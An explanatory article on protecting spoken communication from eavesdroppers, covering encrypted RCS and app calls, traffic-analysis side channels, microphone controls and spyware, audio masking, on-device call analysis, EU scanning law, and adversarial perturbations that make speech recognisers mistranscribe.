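Until 2026, an iPhone and an Android phone could not exchange end-to-end encrypted messages through the apps that came with them. RCS, the carriers' replacement for SMS text messages, now makes this possible. Google and Apple began the rollout on 11 May 2026, with encryption on by default for Android users with the latest Google Messages and for iPhone users with iOS 26.5 and a supported carrier (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*). Neither the two companies nor the carriers can read the encrypted messages (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). The rules written by the GSMA, the carriers' trade body, cover "other user-provided content" as well as text (GSMA, 2026, *Rich Communication Suite*), so a voice clip sent this way should have the same protection.

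Coverage depends on the carrier and is still patchy:

- In the United States, AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon and many prepaid brands support it. Kellen (2026), in *How to Encrypt RCS Messages Between Android and iPhone*, noted in September that the iPhone setting was still labelled beta.
- Japan's three big carriers supported encrypted RCS between the two kinds of phone by September, as ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026) reported.
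- In Switzerland, it appeared on Swisscom's network in a test version of iOS in November. Swisscom would not confirm a launch date, and there was no news from its two rivals, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *iOS 27.3 Beta*.
- In Australia, Telstra began offering RCS to Android users on 16 November and expects iPhones to follow after Apple's December update, Telecompaper's *Telstra begins RCS messaging rollout across Australian network* reported. Optus and Vodafone customers have to wait.

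End-to-end encryption for RCS messages works only if both people's carriers and software support it, and one member without support leaves a whole group chat unencrypted. A small lock icon is the only sign that a chat is encrypted. Daring Fireball's *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026) advises users to assume that an RCS chat is unencrypted unless they check every time. This is sound advice for anything sensitive, because a chat may lose encryption when a friend changes carrier.

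RCS also does not protect ordinary voice calls. The GSMA added video calls to the standard in March 2026, but PhoneArena's *I criticized Google Messages over RCS* reported that the feature had not yet reached a stable version of Google Messages. For live speech, people choose between a carrier call and an app.

| Choice | Who can decrypt it on the way | What it costs the users |
| --- | --- | --- |
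| Carrier call | Both carriers | Nothing extra; it works with any phone |
| End-to-end encrypted app call | Nobody, if the keys are genuine | Both need the same app and a data connection, and a state can block the app |
| Voice message in such an app | Nobody, if the keys are genuine | Copies remain on both phones |
| RCS message with the lock icon | Nobody, if the keys are genuine | Both carriers must support it, and users must look for the icon |
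| RCS message without the lock icon, or SMS | At least one company on the route | Nothing extra |

Governments can block calling apps. In August 2025 Russia began restricting calls in WhatsApp and Telegram, which it said fraudsters were using. Russian carriers are required to record the calls of people who go back to ordinary phone lines.

### What officials advised after the telecom intrusions

The Salt Typhoon intrusions into American carriers led US officials to recommend encrypted calling. Cooley's *Federal Law Enforcement Recommends Encrypted and Ephemeral Messaging* (2025) describes a press call on 3 December 2024 in which officials from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned against unencrypted texts and calls. CISA's Jeff Greene told reporters that "encryption is your friend" and recommended encrypted voice calls to people who could make them.

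Two weeks later, CISA (2024) advised "highly targeted" people, meaning those in senior government or political positions, to assume that all communications between mobile devices and internet services were at risk of interception or manipulation. The guidance, *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), recommends using only end-to-end encrypted communications and checking what data an app collects before choosing it. It also mentions disappearing messages as a useful feature.

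The advice carries unusual weight because the FBI depends on wiretaps and has long complained about encryption. CISA wrote it for a few thousand people at most, but an intruder inside a carrier can copy an ordinary customer's calls as easily as a senator's. Encrypted apps are free, so anyone with a smartphone has little reason to wait until they count as highly targeted before using them.

### What an observer still learns

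Encrypting a call doesn't hide that it took place. An app call does not appear in the carrier's call records, but the carrier can see data flowing to and from the app's relay. Someone watching both phones' connections can match the start and end times. If the app connects the phones directly, each phone also receives the other's internet address, which gives a rough location. Signal and WhatsApp have a setting that sends every call through a relay instead, which somewhat reduces sound quality. *Hope of Delivery* (2022) presents a way to extract messenger users' locations from delivery receipts.

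App companies differ in how much metadata they keep. When American prosecutors subpoenaed Signal in 2021, it could provide only the dates each account was created and last connected. Some networks also hide who is talking to whom, but they pass messages through several computers that mix and delay them. *Audio Engineering Considerations for a Modern Mixnet*, from the developers of one such network, Katzenpost, explains that limited capacity can make live calls impossible, so the developers plan mainly for recorded clips.

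An encrypted call can also reveal when someone is speaking. To save data, phones send only an occasional small packet of background noise while a speaker is silent. *Watching your call* (2023) shows that someone monitoring the radio signal of a 4G or 5G call can recognise these packets, which are 6 bytes long and arrive as rarely as every 160 milliseconds instead of every 20. *Side-Channel VoIP Profiling Attack against Customer Service Automated Phone System* (2023) used similar patterns to recognise encrypted internet calls to the automated lines of shops, airlines, banks and insurers, which play the same recordings to every caller.

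### Guessing words from packet sizes

Encrypted calls can reveal more than pauses if they use a variable-rate codec. Such a codec uses more data for sounds that are hard to compress, and the standard encryption for internet calls leaves each packet's length unchanged. *Spot me if you can*, by Wright, Ballard and colleagues, demonstrated this in 2008 with Speex, a codec that many internet call programs used at the time. The "a" in "artificial" typically took about 90 bytes per packet and the "t" about 62, so a spoken phrase produced a recognisable series of packet sizes.

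To search for a phrase, the software looked up the sounds in each word, then strung together examples of the packet sizes those sounds produce. It made a few hundred of these sequences for each phrase and used them to fit a statistical model of a kind biologists use to find related proteins. The model allows for extra or missing packets, because people say a phrase slightly differently each time. The software then slid the model along the encrypted call and reported stretches that fitted it well. It didn't need a recording of the speaker or of anyone saying the phrase.

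Wright and colleagues tested how well software could find 122 sentences in simulated calls, assembled from sentences read aloud by 168 Americans. The software found 50% of the occurrences, and 51% of its reports were correct. When the threshold was chosen in advance, as a real eavesdropper would have to choose it, the software found 32%, and 75% of its reports were correct. It did best on phrases lasting at least three seconds, and found "Young children should avoid exposure to contagious diseases" 99% of the time with no false reports. A short phrase such as "North gate" would be much harder to find. When background noise made up a quarter of the sound, the software found only 22%. The danger to real calls is lower than these results suggest, because any given phrase is very rare in them and far more of the reports would be false.

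In *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations* (2011), White, Matthews and colleagues tried to transcribe encrypted calls without searching for a phrase chosen in advance. Their software classified groups of packets as sounds, corrected unlikely sequences using the rules of English, divided the sounds into words and picked the nearest dictionary entries. They scored the transcripts on a scale used for machine translation, where a score above 0.5 usually means the text is understandable. For two sentences the software had learned from other speakers, 91% and 98% of the transcripts scored above 0.5. For sentences it had not learned, only 2.3% did. One of the best turned "Change involves the displacement of form" into "Codes involves the displacement of aim".

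Those figures also depend on the assumption that the software knows where each sound begins and ends. When the team dropped this assumption in a small test, the top tenth of transcripts averaged 0.19. An eavesdropper in 2011 could therefore sometimes confirm a suspected sentence but could not follow a conversation. Neural networks are much better now, so an attack on the same data would probably do better.

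The remedy is to make every packet the same size. Wright and colleagues found that rounding packets up to multiples of 256 bits reduced the share of phrases detected from 50% to 4% and increased the data sent by 16.5%. This adds about 1.8 megabytes an hour to a call that averages 24 kilobits per second. The actual increase is somewhat higher because a phone must also send packets during silences, and each person in a two-way call is silent for more than half of it.

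In 2012 the internet's main standards body adopted *Guidelines for the Use of Variable Bit Rate Audio with Secure RTP* (Perkins and Valin, 2012). Valin had created Speex, the codec in both attacks. He and Perkins considered variable rates safe for casual conversation, but advised against them for highly sensitive calls and for valuable recorded messages, which are the easiest to recognise. For these, they recommended a constant rate or padding all packets to one size. They added that apps that send less data during silences should wait a random moment before cutting back, to hide the length of short words such as spoken digits.

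Some apps have followed this advice. Tox, a messaging system without central servers, switched to a constant bitrate, and its change note, *fix: Use Opus in the CBR mode*, mentions that Signal uses one too. There seems to be no equally clear public confirmation for WhatsApp or FaceTime. This is a reason to prefer Signal for a very sensitive call, but a weak reason to avoid the others, since the alternative for most people is a carrier call, which can be listened to directly.

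### The dispute over lawful access

Police object that end-to-end encryption blocks investigations that a court has approved. If a judge finds probable cause to tap a suspected kidnapper's phone, the carrier can deliver the calls within hours, but an app company has nothing useful to deliver. The suspect has gained protection from a lawful search by installing a free app, and the victim suffers for it. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed that the company silently add an investigator to the suspect's encrypted chat or call, so nobody would have to weaken the cipher.

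Critics replied that the app would have to hide the extra participant from its users. It would need to accept keys that the company's server had secretly added and suppress the warning, which is the attack that comparing codes is meant to reveal. Every copy of the app would have this ability, and people with access to the server could turn it on for anyone. The breaches of carriers' wiretap systems in Greece and the United States support this worry. They show that professional operators have failed to protect a simpler system, though they don't prove that a safe version is impossible.

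The other reply is that police can still investigate individual suspects. With a warrant they can seize a phone, obtain an unencrypted backup, request metadata, persuade the other speaker to cooperate, or put software on the suspect's phone that records calls before encryption. German law has allowed police to use such software since 2017, but in 2025 the constitutional court ruled this disproportionate for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less.

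Targeted access to devices is slower and more expensive than a wiretap and sometimes doesn't work, so some investigations will fail. It also gives the state a reason to leave phones insecure. But the expense limits how many people a state can monitor this way, whereas it could afford to transcribe everyone's carrier calls. A rule that made encrypted calls as easy to tap as ordinary ones would remove that limit for every government that could compel or hack the company. Targeted access under a court's control seems the better option. Proposals to check content on the phone before encryption raise separate problems.

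### A journalist calling a source

Suppose a journalist wants to speak to an official who may be dismissed or prosecuted for talking to the press. She can decide how to make the call in this order:

1. Would it harm the source if someone learned only that they had been in contact? If so, she should not ring the source's usual number even once, because the carrier will record it. A meeting in person, arranged through someone both trust, is safer than any call.
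2. Could someone have tampered with either phone, or does the source's employer manage it? If so, encryption will not help. They need a different phone, or a meeting.
3. Can both install an end-to-end encrypted app? Signal is a good default, because it keeps little metadata and uses a constant audio rate. The source should install it on a personal phone, away from the office network.
4. Have they compared codes? They should do it in person, or through a channel that an eavesdropper on the app would not also control. They should also check the app's list of linked devices for any that they don't recognise.
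5. Have both changed the settings? They should turn on call relaying and disappearing messages, and turn off chat backups.
6. They should then call, and not send voice messages, so that no recording remains on either phone unless one of them makes it.
7. If the source has only an ordinary phone, the journalist should say nothing on it that she would not want an investigator to read in a transcript, and ask to meet.

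## Controlling what can listen on the phone

End-to-end encryption cannot protect a call from software on the phones themselves. An ordinary app has to ask the operating system for access to the microphone, and the system can refuse. Spyware such as LANDFALL takes over the operating system, so its operator can usually switch off or get around any control the system enforces, including microphone permissions.

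### Microphone controls and what defeats them

On both iPhones and Android phones, an app cannot record until the user gives it permission to use the microphone. Android users can also grant permission for one session only, and Android withdraws it from apps they haven't opened for a few months. Users can therefore stop a torch app or a puzzle game from recording. The permission system offers much less protection against an app with a plausible reason to record. Soundcomber, the trojan that collected card numbers, posed as something like a voice memo app, so anyone who wanted voice memos would have let it use the microphone.

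Permission also covers all the code inside the app, including code the developer took from an advertising company, and it doesn't limit where the audio goes. An iPhone app may use Apple's recogniser to transcribe speech if the user separately agrees. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the audio may then go to Apple.

The coloured dot that appears when an app uses the microphone can alert the user to a game that is recording, but it doesn't block the recording. During a call the dot is already on, so it can't warn the user that something else is also listening. Spyware can also hide the dot. In early 2026 researchers at the security company Jamf described how Predator, a commercial spyware product, hides it on iPhones. When a sensor switches on, the system notifies the software that draws the screen. Predator intercepts the notification, so no dot appears.

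Android's privacy dashboard and the iPhone's App Privacy Report list which apps have used the microphone and when, although iPhone owners have to switch the report on. The list can reveal microphone use the owner didn't notice, such as a shopping app using it during a meeting. It covers a week at most, so someone who checks only occasionally will miss most of the use. It doesn't show what the app recorded, and spyware that controls the system can keep itself off the list.

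Recording a phone call takes more than microphone permission. Android blocks call recording, but apps long got around this by using accessibility access, a powerful permission meant for helping people with disabilities. In May 2022 Google banned apps in its store from using it to record calls. Apps from elsewhere still can, and a jealous partner could install one in a few minutes alone with an unlocked phone. On iPhones, recording apps usually add a third line to the call, which leaves a copy with the company that runs the line. None of these limits stops the person at the other end from putting the call on loudspeaker and recording it with a second device.

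Phones with Android 12 or later have a switch that cuts off the microphone for all apps, and apps that try to record get silence. This is the easiest way to protect a conversation near the phone, since the owner doesn't have to work out which app to distrust. iPhone owners have to withdraw permission app by app. The Android switch is software, so spyware may be able to bypass it.

Purism's Librem 5 and Pine64's PinePhone, two niche phones that run Linux, have a hardware switch that disconnects the microphone, and software cannot reconnect it. With all three of its switches off, the Librem 5 also cuts power to the motion sensors, which can pick up traces of speech. Calls need the microphone, so the switch protects only conversations near the phone. Owners of ordinary phones get most of the benefit by leaving the phone in another room. Turning the phone off is less reliable, because malware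 can fake a shutdown and keep the microphone running, as the security company ZecOps demonstrated on an iPhone in 2022.

Few of these controls work once spyware is on the phone, so keeping it out matters more. Installing updates promptly helps. For example, Samsung's update closed the flaw that LANDFALL exploited. Likely targets can turn on the iPhone's Lockdown Mode, which disables features that spyware has often attacked, such as most kinds of message attachment. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attack on the iPhone of someone working for a civil society organisation in Washington, and Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked it.

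### Drowning out the voice

Most of these controls don't stop an app that misuses a permission it legitimately holds. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the app's recordings useless instead of preventing them.

*Exploiting Sound Masking for Audio Privacy in Smartphones* (Tung and Shin, 2019) describes SafeChat, an app meant to protect sensitive speech, such as a card number that a customer reads out to her bank. While she speaks, her phone's loudspeaker plays a masking sound that the bank has generated. A malicious app on her phone records her voice and the masking sound together. The bank receives the same mixture but can subtract the masking sound because it knows what it sent.

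Subtracting it is difficult because the microphone doesn't pick up exactly what the bank sent. The recording *r* is

$$r = H_s(s) + H_m(m) + n$$

where *s* is the secret, *m* the masking sound and *n* the background noise. *H*ₛ and *H*ₘ stand for the changes each sound undergoes on its way into the recording, such as echoes off the walls and distortion in the loudspeaker. The bank knows *m* but not *H*ₘ.

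To find *H*ₘ, SafeChat uses a masking sound that combines random noise with decoy digits, which are recordings of people reading out other numbers. Random noise has nothing in common with speech, so the bank's software can adjust its estimate of *H*ₘ until as little of the noise as possible remains. The software then applies the same estimate to its own copy of the decoys and subtracts the result, leaving the customer's number. It could not learn *H*ₘ from the decoys alone, because they sound too much like the customer's number.

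Google's speech recogniser got 99% of the words right in unmasked eight-digit numbers, about 0.1% in masked ones, and 95% after SafeChat removed the masking sound. The masking sound in the malicious app's recording was up to 26 decibels stronger than the bank's recovered recording, or about 400 times the energy. None of the 317 people Tung and Shin recruited online could fully make out the masked numbers.

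Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so the 0.1% score shows how badly a 2019 recogniser handled the noise, not that the recording held no trace of the number. A recogniser trained on masked speech might do better. The customer also has to use the loudspeaker and speak her number aloud, so people in the room can hear it. Spyware in control of the phone could copy the masking sound before it reaches the loudspeaker and subtract it, as the bank does.

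*Defending Against Microphone-Based Attacks with Personalized Noise* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the harder case of an attacker who controls the whole phone, has samples of the owner's voice to train a recogniser on, and will listen to the recording personally if the recogniser fails. Its defence, MyBabble, therefore runs on a separate device. During a face-to-face conversation, the owner lays an earbud directly on the phone's microphone, and the earbud plays noise that is loud to the microphone but doesn't disturb people nearby.

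The noise is a crowd of voices, which changes constantly and covers most of the frequencies of speech. Software can sometimes separate one voice from a crowd if that voice sounds different from the others. MyBabble makes this harder by using a neural network to make all the background voices sound like the owner. Samples of her voice are then much less useful to the attacker.

Researchers measure the strength of such noise with the signal-to-noise ratio:

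$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{energy of the speech}}{\text{energy of the noise}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 the noise has ten times the energy. Liu and colleagues found that MyBabble defeated speech recognition at moderate ratios, which are easy to reach with an earbud on the microphone. However, they tested it with a single microphone, and most phones have several. An attacker could listen through an uncovered one, or compare two to work out which direction each sound came from. MyBabble also can't protect a phone call, because the other person would hear the babble too.

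Ultrasonic jammers need no contact with the phone. They emit sound too high for people to hear, which a microphone's electronics distort into audible frequencies. Tones at 25,000 and 26,000 hertz, for instance, leave a false tone at 1,000 hertz in the recording. The range is short, and a jammer can also disrupt a bystander's hearing aid. *InfoMasker* (2023) presented a jammer whose noise is built from speech sounds. When the noise was as strong as the speech, every recogniser in its tests got fewer than half the words right. This may still not protect a conversation, because people repeat important words and an eavesdropper needs to catch each one only once.

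No major phone maker seems to have adopted any of these systems. Masking has the advantage of hiding speech from human listeners too, while computed perturbations are designed to leave it intelligible to them. But an attacker can keep the masked recording and try again years later with better voice-separation software.

### Scam warnings and call transcripts

Phone makers have started to analyse calls for the owner's benefit. In May 2024 Google demonstrated software that listens to a call for signs of fraud, and in November it began offering this on its Pixel phones in the United States. A model on the phone looks for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee who wants an urgent transfer, and the phone warns the owner during the call. The feature is off by default and doesn't run on calls with saved contacts. The phone beeps at the start of the call and during it, so the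 other speaker can tell that software is listening. Google says it neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere.

Because scams are common, this kind of monitoring avoids most of the false-alarm problem that affects searches for terrorists. If one call in 50 from an unknown number is a scam, and the software catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other calls, then about 62% of its warnings are right. The owner can judge each warning at once because she is on the call. These rates are assumptions, and Google seems not to have published its own.

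Call transcripts affect the caller more, because they leave a text behind. Since 2024 iPhones have been able to record a call after announcing this to both speakers, and they save the recording and a transcript in the Notes app. Call Notes, a similar feature on Pixel phones, also summarises the call. The friend who hears "Meet me at the north gate at nine" may have the sentence in writing for years. If she syncs her notes to iCloud and hasn't turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can read them.

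### Live Rewind and Siri Recap

In September 2026 Apple announced two features that process speech outside phone calls. They require one of its newest watches and a recent iPhone, and were still in testing in early December. When the wearer double-presses the watch's crown, Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of nearby speech as text. Siri Recap listens for a period the wearer sets, which can be all day, and writes summaries of the conversations it picks up.

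Apple has published an unusually detailed account of how Siri Recap handles speech. The watch processes the audio in a part of its chip that the operating system cannot read, encrypts it and sends it to the same kind of protected area on the iPhone. There the phone transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. The condensed text goes to Apple's servers, where a larger model writes the summary and sends it back. Apple does not keep the audio or the text, and it cannot read the summaries. The wearer can have summaries deleted automatically after up to seven days. Live Rewind runs entirely on the watch and phone unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it.

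These measures protect the wearer better than the people nearby. Live Rewind plays a chime even when the watch is on silent, but Siri Recap gives no cue (Rijo, 2026, *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*). Apple says that Siri Recap favours conversations in which the wearer takes part and leaves out sensitive details such as financial data. The feature doesn't label speakers, but its summaries can include names that someone mentions.

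In tests, Siri Recap summarised conversations that the wearer wasn't part of. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, reports that the watch summarised a barista's talk with other customers in a café, which Cox hadn't consciously heard. Over a weekend at home, it summarised Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. End-to-end encryption would not have protected that call, because the watch picked up the voice in the air. This was one reporter's trial of unfinished software, but the watch summarised these conversations without Cox trying to spy on anyone.

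AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) was milder. After a day's use, its reviewer found clear privacy boundaries but little use for either feature.

In *Watch what you say*, the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) objects that Apple hasn't explained how other people can opt out, and expects rivals to copy the idea with weaker safeguards. He also cites a Bloomberg report in which lawyers warned of conflicts with the laws of American states that require everyone's consent to a recording. Apple can reply that no recording exists, but that may not be enough in California, where the law also forbids using a device to eavesdrop on a confidential conversation. A summary does exist, and a court could order the wearer to produce it.

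### Processing on the phone or on a server

Whether speech leaves the phone depends on the feature:

| Feature | What leaves the phone | Whose speech it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's scam detection | Nothing, according to Google | Both speakers, with beeps |
| Call Notes on Pixel phones | Nothing, unless the owner shares or backs up the notes | Both speakers, after an announcement |
| Live Rewind | Nothing, unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it | Anyone within range, with a chime |
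| Siri Recap | A condensed transcript, which goes to Apple's servers | Anyone within range, with no signal |
| Other apps that use Apple's recogniser | Possibly the audio itself | Anyone the app records |

If the audio stays on the phone, a hacker who breaks into the company's servers cannot steal it, and a court cannot make the company hand it over. But the company wrote the model and can replace it with an update. Outside researchers have some chance of noticing the change, because the new version runs on phones they own.

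A company can normally change the software on its servers without anything happening on the phone. Apple tries to prevent this with Private Cloud Compute, whose software outside experts can inspect. In June 2026 Apple extended it to data centres run by partners, including Google. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Apple executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes said Apple's devices will connect only to software that Apple has signed. A signature proves that Apple approved the software, but it does not limit what Apple might approve later, for instance under a new law.

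### The dispute over client-side scanning

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. When Google demonstrated its scam detector in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs Signal, called it "incredibly dangerous" because she thought it would make such scanning easier to introduce. She argued that software that detects the pattern of a scam could, with a small change, detect that of someone seeking an abortion or a worker exposing an employer.

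Google defends its scam detection by saying that nothing leaves the device. That is a good answer to the complaint that Google is listening, but Whittaker objects to what the software could become. Scam detection warns the phone's owner about the caller. To turn it into surveillance, a company would have to change the list of patterns it looks for and send the result to somebody else. Neither change is technically hard once a model has access to live calls.

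Phones already had microphones, dictation software and automatic updates, so a government able to compel Google or Apple arguably never needed a scam detector to start from. This weakens Whittaker's argument but doesn't refute it. In 2016 Apple resisted an American court order to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, partly by arguing that the court could not force it to write new software. A company has less room for that argument if the software already exists and the government only wants to change the list of what it listens for.

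In August 2021 Apple announced its own form of client-side scanning, in which iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Within weeks researchers had produced harmless pictures that the matching software confused with others. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later explained that scanning for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance of other kinds possible.

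Child protection groups disagree. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation argued in 2025 that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Their case is strongest for images, because software can compare a photo with a fixed list and learn nothing about photos that don't match. There is no such list for speech, because people hardly ever say a sentence exactly the same way twice. A scanner would have to transcribe every call and judge its meaning, and it would make the same kinds of recognition errors as any other monitoring system.

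Scam detection is easy to defend if the phone's owner can switch it off and only she sees the result. That defence would not apply to a scanner that reported to the police, even if it did all its analysis on the phone.

### Whether EU scanning rules cover speech

No EU law currently allows companies to scan calls or voice messages for child sexual abuse. Such scanning needs an exception to the ePrivacy directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) provides the current exception, which lets companies voluntarily search other private messages and report what they find. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that do so.

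Article 1 excludes "the scanning of audio communications" and communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message on the phone just before the app encrypts it. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* records that an earlier exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228. The new exception, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028.

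Negotiators are still working on a permanent law, which critics call "chat control". According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the European Commission's 2022 draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages, which the Parliament and the member states later rejected. It is less clear whether the permanent law will cover speech. The Council of the EU's June 2026 note on the talks, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, records provisional agreement on the law's scope "with the exception of the application of the Regulation to audio communications".

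Whether the law covers audio matters because of a separate dispute about what companies may look for. At least nine countries want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. If the law covered audio and allowed searches for grooming, a company could have a legal basis for transcribing unencrypted voice messages and flagging suspicious ones. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and to particular users, with a judge's approval. Under those limits, a company would have little reason to use speech recognition.

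Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted communications from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought it far from certain that they would. If they fail, the temporary law, which excludes audio, remains in force until April 2028.

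## Altering speech so that machines misread it

End-to-end encryption helps only if the caller and her friend can install the same app. If they can't, she could still alter her speech before it enters the network so that her friend understands it but an eavesdropper's software mistranscribes it. A change calculated to do this is called an adversarial perturbation.

### Why a small change can mislead a recogniser

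Quiet random noise causes few errors in speech recognition. Noise of the same loudness can cause far more if software calculates it from the recogniser's own settings. Suppose, to simplify, that a recogniser distinguishes "nine" from "five" by multiplying each of the 16,000 samples in a two-second sentence by a weight and adding up the results. Anyone who knows the weights can nudge each sample up or down by the same small amount, whichever way moves the total towards "five". If the weights are all about the same size, the nudges together have about 16,000 times the effect of one. Random nudges mostly cancel out, so together they typically have only about 126 times the effect of one (the square root of 16,000). The calculated noise therefore moves the total about 126 times as far as random noise of the same loudness.

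Real recognisers are much more complicated than a sum, but software can still work out which way to move each sample to increase a recogniser's errors. Engineers use the same calculation to train neural networks. The software moves each sample slightly, recalculates and repeats, often hundreds of times.

Recognisers have also learned to rely on faint components of speech that the human brain ignores, according to Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019). In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, they split recordings of speech into components, deleted the faintest and put the rest back together. People could still follow the result, but recognisers often failed. One turned "no evil" into "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

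### What a live call demands

Researchers first built perturbations for finished recordings, where they could fit each change to the words. They can't do this for a live call because the caller has not yet said the words. She needs a universal perturbation, which engineers compute in advance and which works on any speech. She also can't find out which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, so she depends on the perturbation transferring, or working against recognisers it was not built on.

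The alteration must also be fast. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets telephone standards, advises networks to keep the one-way delay below 400 milliseconds, and conversation starts to suffer at much shorter delays. Finally, her friend has to follow the speech without asking her to repeat things, because each repetition is another chance for the recogniser to transcribe them correctly.

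These demands conflict. A louder perturbation misleads more recognisers but is harder for the friend to listen to. Software can keep a perturbation quieter by fitting it to each sentence, but this takes more time.

### Early tools

Most speech recognisers in 2018 began by condensing each slice of sound into a short list of numbers that roughly imitates human hearing, though they otherwise differed a good deal. In *HASP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2018) designed noise to disrupt that step. They ran the software on a Nexus 5, an Android phone from 2013, where it altered the speech before any app received it. After ten rounds of calculation, the noise gave the open recogniser DeepSpeech a word error rate of 84.5%. On six other recognisers the rate ranged from 51% (Google's) to 78%.

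Xu and colleagues allowed a delay of 450 milliseconds for a phone call. On the Nexus 5, the first round of calculation took about 302 milliseconds and each further round took 42, so ten rounds would take about 680. Four rounds would fit within the limit, and in the team's desktop tests, four rounds gave a word error rate of 72%. The team reported no test with listeners.

Abdullah and colleagues sent altered words through AT&T's 4G network to an iPhone. Deleting faint frequencies generally still caused recognition errors, although it was less effective against two of the recognisers. In a separate test, 61 people transcribed a one-minute recording over the phone and got 90% of the altered parts right, compared with 98% of the unaltered parts. The team reported no significant difference, but it had set a stricter threshold than usual. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was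 2.4%, which most researchers would count as significant, so the alteration probably does make speech slightly harder to understand.

The software must adjust this method for each recording, querying a recogniser up to 15 times to find the right amount to delete. The team used the amount of distortion each recogniser could tolerate to estimate how often audio altered to defeat one would also defeat another, but did not test this directly. Audio altered to defeat Google's recogniser for phone calls, the hardest to mislead, should also defeat the others 42–87% of the time. Audio altered to defeat DeepSpeech should defeat Google's phone recogniser only 3% of the time.

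Neural Voice Camouflage, which Mia Chiquier and colleagues at Columbia University presented in 2022, dealt with the delay by predicting the noise it would need. A neural network used the last two seconds of speech to calculate noise to play over the speech that followed. The noise raised the word error rate of the recogniser it was designed to disrupt from about 11% to 80%. When the team retrained the recogniser on camouflaged speech, it still got about half the words wrong.

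### A three-second pattern added by a microphone

Mathov and colleagues tried to defeat the whole monitoring chain they had described, including the topic detector. Their device, made of a microphone and a small programmable circuit board, plugs into a computer and behaves like any other USB microphone. The board adds a repeating three-second pattern of noise to the speech, so neither the computer nor any spyware on it receives clean audio from the device. However, most phones and laptops have a built-in microphone, which spyware could switch on to record the voice directly.

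To find the pattern, the team took 2,500 audiobook clips, each nine seconds long, and added the pattern to each clip three times in a row. Software then adjusted the pattern δ to minimise

$$c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 - L\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta^{k})\big)$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the recogniser's output for the clip *x*, and δᵏ is the pattern repeated *k* times, three in this case. *L* measures how far the output for the altered clip departs from the original output, so a larger *L* makes the total smaller. The other term, weighted by the constant *c*, penalises loud patterns. A fixed ceiling also limits how much the pattern can change any sample. The team tried ceilings from 70 to 400 on a scale where samples can reach 32,767. A user can make the pattern louder or quieter during a call by multiplying it by a constant, which worked about as well as computing a new pattern.

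The team then tested the pattern on 60 recorded debating speeches by ten people. It fed the altered recordings straight into DeepSpeech, the recogniser used to build the pattern, and passed the transcripts to a commercial topic detector. A recording counted as private only if the detector found none of the topics it had found in the clean version. The detector identified under 30% with a ceiling of 150, under 20% with 200, and nothing with 300 or 400.

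The pattern worked less well in real calls. The team played the speeches through loudspeakers to the device during Skype calls, using a quieter pattern with about one-fiftieth of the speech's energy. At the receiving end, the system still found a topic with a confidence of at least 0.95 in an average of 18.5% of each speaker's recordings, and one with a confidence of at least 0.8 in 32.5%. On the speaker's own computer, before Skype compressed the audio, the figures were 5.7% and 10.3%, so compression probably removed part of the pattern. Results for Zoom, Slack and Google Meet were similar.

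The averages also hide large differences between speakers. For three of the ten speakers, the detector found nothing at either threshold, but for another it found a topic in five of eight recordings at the stricter threshold and seven of eight at the looser one. Someone who tried the device on their own voice could therefore badly misjudge how well it protects a colleague. Longer speeches generally leaked more information.

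The pattern was only modestly better than plain noise. Over Google Meet, where the random noise was slightly louder than the pattern, 23% of the original top ten topics remained with the pattern and 30–35% with random noise. The test also favoured the speaker, who knew exactly which recogniser the eavesdropper had, and the recogniser's design dated from 2014. The team did not ask listeners how well they understood the calls.

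An eavesdropper can also remove the pattern. Mathov and colleagues found that noise cancellation could undo most of the effect using a short stretch of background without speech, so they suggested playing the pattern only while someone speaks. The repetition may be another weakness, though this is an inference that assumes compression treats each repeat alike. A five-minute call contains 100 repeats of a three-second pattern. If the eavesdropper aligned and averaged them, the pattern would stay the same, but the speech would shrink to about a hundredth of its energy because it differs each time. Speech that began with 50 times the pattern's energy would end up with half the pattern's energy, leaving a rough copy of the pattern to subtract.

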